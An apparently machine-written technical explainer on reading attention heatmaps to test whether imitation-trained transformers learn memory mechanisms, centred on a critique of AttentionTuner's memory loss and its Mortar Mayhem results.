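# Using attention heatmaps to check whether an imitation-trained transformer has learned a memory mechanism

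## What is an attention heatmap, and what would memory look like on one?

An attention heatmap shows where a transformer draws its information from. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or a robot's successive camera images, and at each position it blends in information from other positions. The proportions of the blend are called attention weights. They are numbers between 0 and 1, and a heatmap plots them as a grid of coloured cells. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and remarked in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

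Researchers also use these heatmaps to look for memory in transformers trained to act. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) trained transformers to copy an expert in small grid worlds where the right action often depends on something that appeared many steps earlier. On one of these tasks, they plotted the weights of every attention head to see whether the network had learned to recall the right moment. A head is one of several units that compute such a blend in parallel. How much such a plot can establish depends on how the network computes the weights, which a toy task can illustrate.

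### A task that needs memory

An example task takes place in a corridor and lasts five steps. At step 1, the policy (the trained model that chooses the actions) receives an image containing a red or blue sign. The images at steps 2 to 4 show only bare corridor. At step 5 there are two doors, one red and one blue, and the episode succeeds only if the policy picks the door that matches the sign. The sign is the cue, and step 5 is the decision step.

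The task is partially observable, meaning the current observation does not contain everything the policy needs to act correctly. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022) describes this problem as aliasing, where several different states produce the same observation. For example, a corridor that began with a red sign looks the same at the doors as one that began with a blue sign. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, states the problem formally. Two histories can end in the same present input while the expert's correct action differs, so no function of the present input alone can reproduce the expert.

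A task with five steps and two doors is a small T-maze, a standard memory test. In the version that *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes, each observation is four binary digits, and the two that give the correct side are set only on the first square. In the variant used in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023), the best policy without memory can only guess at the junction and earns an expected return of 0.5, while a policy that remembers the cue earns 1.0. Transformers trained with reinforcement learning in the same study could solve the maze with the cue as much as 1,500 steps back, so the architecture is capable of this kind of recall.

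Less artificial tasks have the same structure. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot place two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon disappears from view once in the bowl, so the robot cannot count them by looking. Even so, most high-performing robot policies receive only the current observation, and Mark and colleagues note that adding past observations often makes imitation worse.

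### What behavioural cloning leaves out

Behavioural cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. An expert records demonstrations, and training adjusts the policy so that it predicts the expert's action at each step. Yue and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{a} \mathbb{1}_{y=a}\,\log \pi(a \mid o)\Big]$$

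Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, D for the demonstrations, y for the expert's action and π(a | o) for the probability the policy gives action a. The indicator equals 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others, so the sum reduces to the log-probability of the expert's action. For a transformer, o includes the observations so far, not just the latest one.

This formula has no term for what the policy should recall. Suppose a policy walks down the corridor perfectly, then chooses between the two doors at random with equal probability. Its loss is zero at steps 1 to 4 and ln 2, about 0.69, at step 5, which averages to 0.14 per step. It agrees with the expert on 90% of actions but fails half of its episodes. The policy can remove the remaining loss only by using the cue, so training does encourage memory, but only through one step in five, or one in a hundred if the corridor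 were a hundred steps long.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap in recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward instead of looking back. In its example, a robot sees which side to grasp an object on and which slot to place it in, and then has to wait. The waiting action depends on neither cue, but the robot must hold these two bits of information throughout the wait. On a benchmark task that required remembering two or three bits over a 100-step delay, none of the paper's 32 training runs passed its test for sufficient memory.

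The loss also doesn't depend on how the network arrives at the right door. It would be the same whether the network fetched the sign's colour directly at step 5 or passed it along from step to step. To address this, Yue and colleagues added labels, called memory dependency pairs, that mark the earlier step to recall for each decision.

### How a head computes its weights

The transformer first turns the observation at each step into a vector. (In Yue and colleagues' model each past action gets a vector too, so the input sequence has two positions per step. The corridor example ignores actions.) A head then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together determine where information comes from, and values determine what that information is. Vaswani and colleagues give the whole operation in one line:

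$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

To compute the output for step 5, the head takes the dot product of step 5's query with the key of every step. A large dot product means a close match. The head then divides each dot product by the square root of d_k, the length of the key vectors, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the gradient through the next operation almost zero. With keys of length 64, a dot product of 24 becomes a score of 3.

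A causal mask then sets the score of every later step to minus infinity, so the policy can't use information from the future. A step can still attend to itself. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose the scores at step 5 are 3 for the sign at step 1 and 0 for each of steps 2 to 5. Exponentiating gives 20.09, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 24.09. The weight on the sign is 20.09 / 24.09, about 0.83, and each other step gets about 0.04. The head's output at step 5 is therefore 0.83 times the value vector of step 1 plus a small contribution from the other steps, which is all that "the head attends to the cue" means.

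The same score gives the sign less weight in a longer corridor. With a hundred steps, a score of 3 on the sign and 0 elsewhere results in a weight of 0.17 on the sign, which is still twenty times the weight on any other step.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins their outputs. It also adds its input back in, so the current observation is passed on even when a head puts almost no weight on the current step. Yue and colleagues used four layers with two heads each, which gives eight heatmaps per episode. In the first layer, the columns correspond to the raw observations. In higher layers they no longer do. For example, the vector at step 4 may already contain the sign's colour because a first-layer head copied it there.

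### Reading the grid

The row is the step that attends and the column is the step it attends to. If the head in the example has scores of 0 everywhere except for the match between step 5 and the sign, its map looks like this:

| Attending step | Step 1 (cue) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (doors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | | |
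| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| 5 | **0.83** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The mask produces the empty triangle. Each row sums to 1, apart from rounding, but columns need not. The top left corner is always bright, whatever the network has learned, because step 1 can attend only to itself and step 2 has only two options. A sensible baseline for a cell in row i is therefore 1/i, the weight it would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The cell in row 5, column 1 stands out because its weight of 0.83 is far above its baseline of 0.20.

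Rows 2 to 4 show evenly spread attention, which means the head averages over everything so far. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020) classifies the heads of speech models as global, vertical or diagonal, and this pattern is the global type.

A bright diagonal means that each step attends mostly to itself or its close neighbours, which for a policy means attending to the present. A bright line parallel to the diagonal, some way below it, means that the head always attends a fixed number of steps back.

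A vertical stripe appears when many later steps attend to one moment. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls this a broadcast pattern and notes that the favoured position is often the first one. In the corridor, the first position is the cue, but some networks put heavy attention weight on an early position that carries little relevant information (an attention sink). A stripe down column 1 could therefore be the policy referring back to the sign throughout the corridor, or it could be an attention sink unrelated to the sign.

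Recall of a specific event should look like an isolated bright cell, with dark cells on either side and above, as in row 5 here. In a corridor of fixed length, however, a head would produce the same bright cell whether it matches the sign's content, always attends most to the first position, or always attends four steps back. Varying the corridor's length and the step at which the sign appears distinguishes these three cases.

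A heatmap's colour scale can also mislead. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained an image model on 72 million attention maps from code-writing models and found that a few very bright cells obscured the rest until they rescaled the weights logarithmically. The rescaling preserves the order of the weights but shrinks the gaps, so a cell at 0.04 can look comparable to one at 0.83. When they fed the language models random tokens, most of the structure vanished. This suggests that the patterns usually reflect something in the input, though at least one map still closely resembled a diagonal pattern from real code.

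A heatmap can only show recall within the context, the stretch of past steps that the transformer receives as input. If the context held only the last three steps, row 5 would have no column for the sign. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) separates short-term from long-term memory at the edge of the context.

### Three claims, and the word "faithful"

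People use a bright cell at row 5, column 1 to support three different claims.

The first is that the head attends to the cue. The map settles this one by itself, at least for the episodes plotted.

The second is that the policy uses the cue. This concerns behaviour and can be tested without a map, by swapping the red sign for a blue one, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the policy now picks the door the blue sign indicates. A change in action is not enough. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) gave robot policies two different pasts leading to an identical present. At one decision in a block-swapping task, changing the memory changed the robot's action in every pair, but both memories led it to the same option, so the memory affected the action without guiding the choice.

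The third claim, that the policy uses the cue through this head, is about the network's internals and can be false even when the other two are true. The head may put 0.83 of its attention on step 1 while another of the eight heads supplies the colour that determines which door the policy chooses. The first claim can also be true without the second, if the value vector at step 1 contains no colour information or later layers don't use it. And a policy may use the cue even when the plotted head spreads its attention evenly.

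An explanation that gets the third claim right is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, whereas a plausible one merely convinces people. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which inputs mattered, which must be tested. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or human-provided correct answers, since those reflect what people think the model should do. The same objection applies to memory checks. If a researcher writes down where an expert would look and finds that the head attends there too, the match shows agreement with the expert but doesn't establish that the policy's choice of door depended on that attention.

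Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree that can vary between models and tasks. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake speech detection, supports this view. It tests attention maps against interventions, which are deliberate changes made to see whether the output changes. In one test condition, the two agreed reasonably well (a correlation of +0.62, p = 0.03). In another, the correlation for the same attention mechanism was −0.28 (p = 0.35), and removing a component that consistently drew attention lowered the error. The maps were numerically stable in both conditions, so a reader could not have used stability to tell which to trust.

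## How is the expected memory pattern written down and compared with a head?

A bright cell counts as recall only if someone has specified beforehand which cells should be bright. Yue and colleagues specify these cells with memory dependency pairs. A pair (p, q), with p earlier than q, means that the expert recalled the observation at step p when choosing the action at step q. The corridor task has a single pair, (1, 5). A decision that depends on several earlier observations has one pair for each.

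The pairs for an episode, together called M, fill in a table of zeros and ones, the expert matrix E:

$$E_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (j,i) \in \mathcal{M} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The indices swap places because the recalled step comes first in a pair, while the table's rows, like the heatmap's, represent attending steps. For the corridor, E is a five-by-five table with a single 1 in row 5, column 1. Each episode has its own E because the same event can happen at different steps.

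### The patterns for six tasks

Yue and colleagues used three tasks from an existing benchmark, Memory Gym (the first three below), and three from their own Long-term Memory Benchmark.

| Task | What the policy has to remember | Memory dependency pairs | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | Ten commands (arrows) to carry out later | (step showing a command, step executing it) | 118 |
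| Mystery Path | The way along an invisible path, after a wrong move sends it back to the start | (step at a neighbouring cell, current step) | 43 on average |
| Searing Spotlights | Its starting position and every move since, because the lights dim within 6 steps | (0, q), (1, q), ..., (q−1, q) | 30 on average |
| Hallway | The object in the start room, which marks the right hallway | (1, q) | 67 on average |
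| Ordering | Which of two objects came first, among the first 18 it met | (first sight of an object, step with the choice) | 68 |
| Counting | Whether an object has appeared an odd or even number of times | (gallery room with the object, query room) | 97 on average |

On a heatmap, Mortar Mayhem should give isolated cells far below the diagonal, and Ordering should give two bright cells in each row where the policy has to choose. In Searing Spotlights, the ones fill the triangle below the diagonal. Hallway's targets all lie in the column of the first observation, which is a problem because attention sinks tend to form there too.

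Yue and colleagues used a program to make all the labels in these experiments, and they chose simple grid worlds partly so that they could write the expert policies by hand and automate the labelling. They also built an interface in which a person clicks on frame p and then on frame q. Labelling ten Mortar Mayhem demonstrations this way took 21 minutes, compared with 8 minutes to record them. Human labels would be less exact, which can reduce performance. On Hallway, randomly shifting both ends of each pair by a step or two cut success from nearly 100% to about 20%.

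*Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception* (2026) uses a language model to read an agent's history, predict the next action and rate each past interaction from 0 to 1 by how much that action depends on it. These labels are a graded version of a row of E. *Mem4Act* (2026), on robot manipulation, trains the memory to answer questions about past events and to reconstruct features of earlier images. It doesn't specify an attention pattern, so a heatmap check would have no E to compare against.

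### The memory loss

AttentionTuner, Yue and colleagues' training method, uses E during training as well as for reading the maps afterwards. It compares E with one head's attention weights A, cell by cell:

$$\mathcal{L}(A,E) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\ell_{ij}, \qquad \ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\log A_{ij} & \text{where } E_{ij}=1 \\ -\log(1-A_{ij}) & \text{where } E_{ij}=0 \end{cases}$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, averaged over the n² cells. A cell where E is 1 adds −log A, which is 0 at a weight of 1 and grows without limit as the weight approaches 0. A cell where E is 0 adds −log(1 − A), which is 0 at a weight of 0. The causal mask sets the cells above the diagonal to 0, so they add nothing.

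In row 5 of the corridor, evenly spread attention gives a loss of −ln 0.2 − 4 ln 0.8, about 2.50, before the division by n². The head with 0.83 on the sign brings this down to 0.35. (The top left cell is a nuisance. Its weight is always 1 but E has a 0 there, so the formula gives infinity. Software has to cap the logarithm there, but the weight can't change anyway.)

The total training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(A,E), \qquad \lambda = 10$$

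where the first term is the behavioural cloning loss. The multiplier is there because the average over n² cells is small. An episode of Mortar Mayhem has 118 steps and so 13,924 cells, almost all of them zeros in E. Yue and colleagues settled on 10 because it worked well across their tasks. Setting it to 0 gives the vanilla transformer. The policy needs no labels once training is over.

The memory loss applies to one head in the first of the four layers. The first layer attends over the raw observations, so a label that points to step p refers to what the policy saw at that step. Using only one head leaves the others free to learn any memory that the labels don't cover.

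The comparison by Yue and colleagues only partly supports this choice. On Mortar Mayhem and Hallway, a single head in a middle layer did as well as one in the first layer, with success near 100%. A single head in the last layer did much worse on Mortar Mayhem, averaging 40%. Applying the loss to every head in the first layer worked as well as applying it to one, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the tasks being simple enough that the labels covered all the memory the policy needed. These results favour avoiding the last layer, but the case for the first layer over a middle one depends on what the columns mean.

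### What a softmax row can match

Binary cross-entropy scores each cell independently, but the weights in a row must sum to 1, so a row with two targets can't have a weight of 1 on both.

Take a row with k targets. Its loss is lowest when no weight goes to other cells, which leaves the sum of −log A over the targets. That sum equals minus the logarithm of the product of the k weights. For positive numbers with a fixed total, the product is largest when they are all equal, so the best weights are 1/k each, and

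$$\text{row loss} \;\ge\; -k\log\frac{1}{k} \;=\; k\log k$$

The floor is 0 for one target, 1.39 for two and 23.0 for ten.

A row with no targets should ideally be all zeros, but the softmax makes its weights sum to 1. Each cell with weight A adds −log(1 − A) to the loss. This function curves upwards, so one large weight adds more loss than several small ones with the same total. The loss is therefore lowest when the row is uniform, with a weight of 1/i on each of the i available steps. This minimum is i log(i/(i−1)), which is close to 1 for long rows.

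The table gives the numbers for a row with 30 available steps, about the average length of an episode in Searing Spotlights.

| Targets in the row | Best weights | Lowest possible loss | Loss with even attention | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 on every step | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 on the target | 0 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 0.5 on each target | 1.39 | 7.75 | 6.37 |
| 29 (every earlier step) | 0.034 on each target | 97.65 | 98.67 | 1.02 |

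The first row is for recalling nothing and the last is for recalling everything, yet their best weights differ only at the current step, which gets 0.033 in one and 0 in the other. That difference is too small to see in a heatmap's colours.

This makes precise Yue and colleagues' remark that, in Searing Spotlights, training a head to attend to all previous tokens "effectively amounts to not focusing on any specific token". The memory loss brought no significant improvement on that task. An untrained head is already close to the target pattern. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), a theoretical analysis of position bias, every head in a newly initialised transformer spreads its attention evenly, with weight 1/i in row i. The memory loss for Searing Spotlights thus starts out very large, but training the head can reduce it by only about 1%.

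The softmax may not be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues also split the pairs for Searing Spotlights among several heads, giving each head fewer targets and a sharper pattern to learn, but this didn't help noticeably either. The policy has to compute the agent's position by adding up its past moves, and labels that mark which steps to attend to don't teach it to add. Evenly spread attention might even suit this task, since the average of all past moves is their sum divided by their number.

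In Counting, even a head that matches E perfectly might not help. It would put an attention weight of 1/k on each of the k gallery rooms that held the object, which averages their value vectors. If these vectors carry the same information about the object, their average is the same for two rooms as for three, and the parity is lost unless another part of the network recovers it.

Language models also count poorly with this kind of attention. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models how many records were scattered through a long text. In the two models they examined most closely, certain heads spread their attention over many records at once when the model answered directly. On texts of about a thousand tokens, median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Shan and colleagues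 suspect that accumulated noise causes the errors, rather than averaging itself.

Even a row with one target never reaches its floor, because a softmax over finite scores leaves some weight on every cell. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) shows that the total weight off the targets is at most N e^(−g), where N is the number of non-target positions and every target's score exceeds every non-target score by at least g. In the corridor, N is 4 and g is 3, so the bound is 0.20, and the actual weight is 0.17. With 117 non-target positions, the bound guarantees that no more than 5% of the weight falls on them if the gap is at least about 7.8.

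### Which tokens do the rows stand for?

All this assumes that E and the head's weights have the same rows and columns, but in Yue and colleagues' model they don't seem to. With one input position for each observation and one for each action, the head's weights over n steps form a 2n-by-2n matrix, while E is n by n. Yet the formula compares the two cell by cell, and the pseudocode passes both to the loss function as if they were the same size. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (Yue, 2025), a thesis, repeats these definitions in its chapter on the method, and neither text explains how the entries of one matrix map to those of the other.

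Both the rows and columns of E seem to stand for observations. According to the caption of the paper's overview figure, a 1 in E means that observation j is recalled at observation i, and the model predicts the action for step q at the position of observation q. In that case, the loss would ignore the weights on past actions. But E could also have been enlarged to cover all 2n positions, with zeros for the actions.

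The derivation above still holds if E covers all positions, but with more cells per row. If the loss covers only observations, the floor of k log k still applies, but the loss for a row without targets can now get close to 0 if the row's weight moves to the action tokens. A map of the observations would then show a dark row for "recall nothing" but not for "recall everything".

Searing Spotlights is also affected. The policy there needs its past moves, and Yue and colleagues describe the expected pattern as attending to all previous actions. In the first layer, the action tokens hold those moves. If the columns of E stand for observations, the labels steer the head towards images taken in the dark and away from the action tokens, which would be another reason the method fails on this task.

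The step numbering also differs, starting at 0 in the labels for Searing Spotlights and at 1 in those for Hallway. Anyone who scores a head against E should check both conventions in the code, because a shift of one column can make a head that matches E perfectly appear not to match at all.

### Scoring a match

The memory loss is a poor measure of how well a head matches E, because its lowest possible value depends on the number of targets. A policy can have a high loss on Searing Spotlights even when it is doing as well as the softmax allows. Most researchers who compare heads with an expected pattern use simpler scores.

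The best-known example comes from language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. To find such heads, the researchers repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged each head's attention weights over the cells where this pattern should appear. They call this the prefix-matching score and average it over ten such sequences. They used random tokens so that a head couldn't pick B simply because B often follows A in ordinary text.

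The expected cells are easy to get wrong here too. One paper's change log from September 2022 records a correction to its definition of prefix matching. The corrected definition measures attention to the tokens *before* the earlier copy of the current token, but the same paper's explanation of the mechanism has the head attend to the token *after* it. Later work, such as *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), uses the token after it. That study found that about 3% of the heads in the language model Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads on the Transformer Circuits Thread, still uses a score of this kind to pick out heads worth looking at.

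Olsson and colleagues called a head an induction head only if it had a high score and its output also raised the probability of the token it attended to. For a policy, the equivalent would be to check whether the head's output makes the correct action more likely, as well as where the head attends.

For E, the closest equivalent of the prefix-matching score is the share of a row's attention that falls on its target cells, which is 0.83 in the corridor. Shan and colleagues use the same quantity for heads that look up one record at a time. For several targets, they also account for coverage by multiplying the share by the effective number of targets attended to and dividing by the actual number. If a row in Ordering has two targets with weights of 0.45 each, the share and the combined score are both 0.90. With weights of 0.89 and 0.01, the share is still 0.90, but the combined score drops to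 0.48. The lower score is appropriate because the policy can't compare two objects if it has looked up only one.

A share means little without its chance level, which for k targets among i available steps is k/i. In row 30 of Searing Spotlights, a head with perfectly even attention has a share of 0.97. One way to correct for this is to subtract the chance level and divide by the most the head could gain:

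$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{share} - k/i}{1 - k/i}$$

The corridor head then scores 0.79 and the even head 0. The correction also helps when a raw weight looks negligible. In an experiment in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), about half of 5,000 tokens were relevant. A head that attended only to those tokens gave them an average weight of 0.0004 each, which is twice the chance level and about as high as the average could go.

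Another useful score is the target cell's rank, which is 1 if the target has the highest weight in its row. In the hundred-step corridor, the cue still has rank 1 even though its weight is only 0.17. Rank does not show how much weight the head puts on the target, so it is best to report it alongside the share.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) show how far such scores can diverge. They studied two robot policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, which take in camera images and a written instruction. Their expected pattern is the set of image patches that contain the robot or the objects for the task, as marked by a simulator. At each step, they averaged the attention from the action positions to the image and computed three scores: the share of attention on the marked patches ("mass"), whether the patch with the most attention was marked ("hit"), and the overlap between the marked patches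 and the tenth of patches with the most attention. The overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Policy | Mass | Hit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| OpenVLA | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

π0.5 matches the pattern slightly better by mass, but OpenVLA is far ahead by hits because it concentrates its attention on a few patches. Both models' overlap scores look low, but the highest possible score depends on the size of the marked area. If that area covered 40% of the image, the overlap would be only 0.25 even if the brightest tenth lay entirely inside it. Shi and colleagues treat the overlap as a conservative measure that depends on the simulator's masks and the patch size.

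The scores are also a poor guide to how much a policy depends on what it attends to. When Shi and colleagues blocked all attention from the action positions to the image, success on the same set of tasks fell from 93.5% to 0% for π0.5 and from 58% to 1% for OpenVLA, even though the two models had very different hit rates.

TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.head_detector` module can compare a head's map with E, or with any other triangular pattern the user supplies, using either the differences between cells or their products. If the comparison uses differences, each row of E should first be divided by its number of targets, or a row with two targets will look wrong even at its best possible weights. The module also has an option to leave out the first token, which is sensible when that token is an attention sink, but on Hallway this could remove the column that holds the cue.

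An untrained copy of the network gives a second baseline, since its attention weights are only roughly uniform and the position encodings can favour some steps. Another check is to score the trained head against the E of a different episode, one where the events fall on different steps. If the score barely drops, the head may be attending to a fixed position regardless of what happened there.

Finally, one episode is too few, because a researcher who looks through all eight of the network's heads is likely to find a match by chance. In row 5 of the corridor, a head with random weights has a one in five chance of putting its highest weight on the sign. If the eight heads were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 83%. It is better to choose the head on one set of episodes and score it on another. Shan and colleagues similarly used separate sets of inputs to find heads and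 to test their effects. The scores should be averaged within each episode and then across episodes, so that episodes with many pairs don't dominate. The heatmaps themselves shouldn't be averaged if the cue's position varies, because the bright cells would blur even if the head attended to the cue every time.

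## What did the heatmap check on Mortar Mayhem find?

For Mortar Mayhem, Yue and colleagues plotted every attention head in a network trained with the memory loss and in a vanilla transformer, and set the maps next to the expert matrix. The head that received the memory loss shows the expected pattern. No head in the vanilla transformer fully shows it, although one partly does. Both findings are weaker evidence about memory than they look, partly because of how the task works.

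### Ten commands on a fixed timetable

*Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) describes Mortar Mayhem as a task with two phases. In the first, the agent can't move and sees ten commands, one at a time. In the second, it has to carry them out in the same order, each time moving to a neighbouring floor tile or staying where it is. A single mistake ends the episode.

The grid version has five possible commands: right, down, left, up and stay. Each command is on screen for three steps, with one blank step after it. Later, the agent has six steps to reach the right tile and must remain there for two. Ecosyste.ms' *Challenging Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, has a formula for the longest possible episode. With these settings it gives

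$$(3+1)\times 10 + (6+2)\times 10 - 2 = 118$$

Yue and colleagues' demonstrations also last 118 steps, so they almost certainly used these settings.

The commands take up the first 40 steps and their execution takes up the rest. A new command appears every 4 steps, but the policy has to execute one only every 8, so it must remember the first for about 40 steps and the tenth for about 76. The heatmap should show a steep line of isolated bright cells that drops two rows for every column. A head that always attends a fixed number of steps back can't produce this line.

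A head that ignores the images and only looks up positions can also produce the bright line, though, because the timetable is the same in every demonstration and the current step number determines where the relevant command was. Pleines and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of the task in which the full list of commands was available at every step. An agent without memory still failed, because it couldn't tell which command was due. An agent that also received the step number completed 9.6 of the ten commands on average. Looking up positions is a legitimate way to solve this task, but it would fail if the commands came at irregular intervals. This would be easy to test, because Memory Gym can draw the durations at random for each episode.

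### Success with and without the memory loss

Yue and colleagues trained the same transformer, with four layers of two attention heads each, on 4,000 demonstrations with and without the memory loss. They trained the version with the memory loss for 300 epochs (passes through the demonstrations) and the vanilla version for 600. They repeated the training at least five times with different random seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes.

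| Task | Demonstrations | Vanilla transformer (% success) | With memory loss (% success) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | 4,000 | 20.8 ± 42.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Mystery Path | 4,000 | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 98.7 ± 0.4 | 0.012 |
| Searing Spotlights | 40,000 | 62.2 ± 5.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 0.546 |
| Hallway | 5,000 | 53.2 ± 28.3 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Ordering | 5,000 | 59.4 ± 22.9 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 0.008 |
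| Counting | 10,000 | 6 ± 0.7 | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 0.261 |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The one for the vanilla transformer on Mortar Mayhem runs from −21% to 63%, although a success rate can't be negative. The interval is this wide because the five runs had very different outcomes. The training loss on this task has two plateaus, long stretches in which it barely falls, and only one vanilla run got past both. If that run succeeded 100% of the time and the other four averaged 1%, the mean would be 20.8 and the interval ± 42.2, exactly as published. So the vanilla figure averages one policy that learned the task with four that didn't.

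This also makes the comparison less lopsided than 99.8 against 20.8 suggests. If each run counts as a pass or a fail, the result is five out of five against one out of five. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.048. The effect is probably real, since the Hallway and Ordering results are in the same direction, but the evidence from Mortar Mayhem alone comes from ten training runs.

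The four failed runs still seem to have remembered something. Guessing ten commands in a row, with five options for each, would succeed about once in ten million episodes. Even if the best vanilla run was perfect, the success rates of the other four must add up to about 4 percentage points, so at least one of them succeeded roughly 1% of the time. A policy that gets each command right independently would need about 63% accuracy per command to reach 1%, compared with 20% from guessing. A partial memory pattern in a failed run would therefore not be surprising.

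Accuracy on single actions barely reflects these failures. The published accuracy curves for Mortar Mayhem lie between 86% and 100% because most of the 118 actions are waiting and need no memory.

### What the maps show

Yue and colleagues plot one panel per head, with the expert matrix repeated at the top. The axes run to about 235, twice the number of steps, so the plotted expert matrix has rows and columns for past actions as well as observations. This supports the reading that they enlarged E to cover all input positions.

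When the memory loss is applied to the first head of the first layer, that head reproduces the expert matrix. Yue and colleagues conclude that the network "effectively acquired" the correct memory mechanism. They also conclude that behavioural cloning alone did not produce the precise mechanism in the vanilla transformer, but they see a "partially accurate memory mechanism" in the first head of its second layer.

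They made both judgements by eye and don't report a score. A score would have helped because the pattern is sparse. If each command has one memory dependency pair, only ten of the 55,696 cells should be bright. The colour scale is also linear from 0 to 1, so a weight of 0.05 on the right cell would look almost as dark as its neighbours, even though it would be several times the head's baseline. "Partially accurate" could mean that the head finds three of the ten commands, that it finds all of them weakly, or that it attends to the right part of the episode without separating the commands.

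Yue and colleagues also don't say how many episodes the maps cover or whether those episodes come from the training data. Yue's thesis reprints the maps with the same description and adds no tests.

### The match was the training target

The main problem with the first finding is that it is circular. The memory loss trained the head towards the same pattern that the researchers then checked for, so the match mainly confirms that training minimised the loss. The match is still slightly informative, because training could have failed and because it shows that a single first-layer head can produce the pattern. But it doesn't show how the network would solve the task without the memory loss.

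The match also doesn't imply that the rest of the network uses what the head retrieves. The memory loss depends only on the attention weights. In the first layer, these depend only on the head's query and key matrices and on the encoders that turn images and actions into vectors, so the gradient of the memory loss never reaches the head's value matrix or any later layer. If the value matrix were all zeros, the head would pass on nothing about the commands, but the map and the memory loss could still both be perfect. Only the behavioural cloning loss trains the network to use the retrieved command.

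The policy's 99.8% success rate is evidence that it uses the supervised head to remember the commands. To succeed that often, it must carry all ten commands forward somehow, and the supervised head is the obvious way to do that. But all eight heads depend on the same image encoder, which the memory loss also changes, so the loss could have made the commands easier for another head to find. Yue and colleagues did not test this directly by disabling the supervised head to see whether success fell.

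### Which vanilla network is on display?

The vanilla maps avoid the circularity because nothing in the training pushed any head towards the expert matrix. They could have been the more informative half of the comparison, but the conclusion depends on which of the five runs Yue and colleagues plotted, and they don't say.

If the maps came from one of the four failed runs, they show a network that had only partly learned the task, so an incomplete pattern would be expected. They would not show how the successful run remembered its commands. That run might have developed the expert's full pattern or achieved the same behaviour another way.

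If the heatmap came from the successful run, a network with only a partial match solved the task almost every time. The precise pattern then isn't necessary, and it would be wrong to call the policy's mechanism "partially accurate". A mismatch could be harmless because each command stays on screen for three steps. A head that attends to a different one of those three images than the labeled one retrieves the same command but misses the target cell. Attention in the second layer is also harder to interpret, since the vectors there already mix information from several steps.

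The labels in the figures would only need to include the run's success rate to settle the matter.

The main text also uses the maps to support a claim about a different task, Mystery Path. The two methods have nearly identical learning curves there after epoch 50, but the policies trained with the memory loss succeed slightly more often (98.7% against 97.3%). Yue and colleagues infer that the memory loss leads to solutions that generalise better, and they refer to the learned maps for the differences in memory mechanism. But those maps show Mortar Mayhem, where most vanilla runs never learned the task, so they are not evidence about two policies that both learned Mystery Path well.

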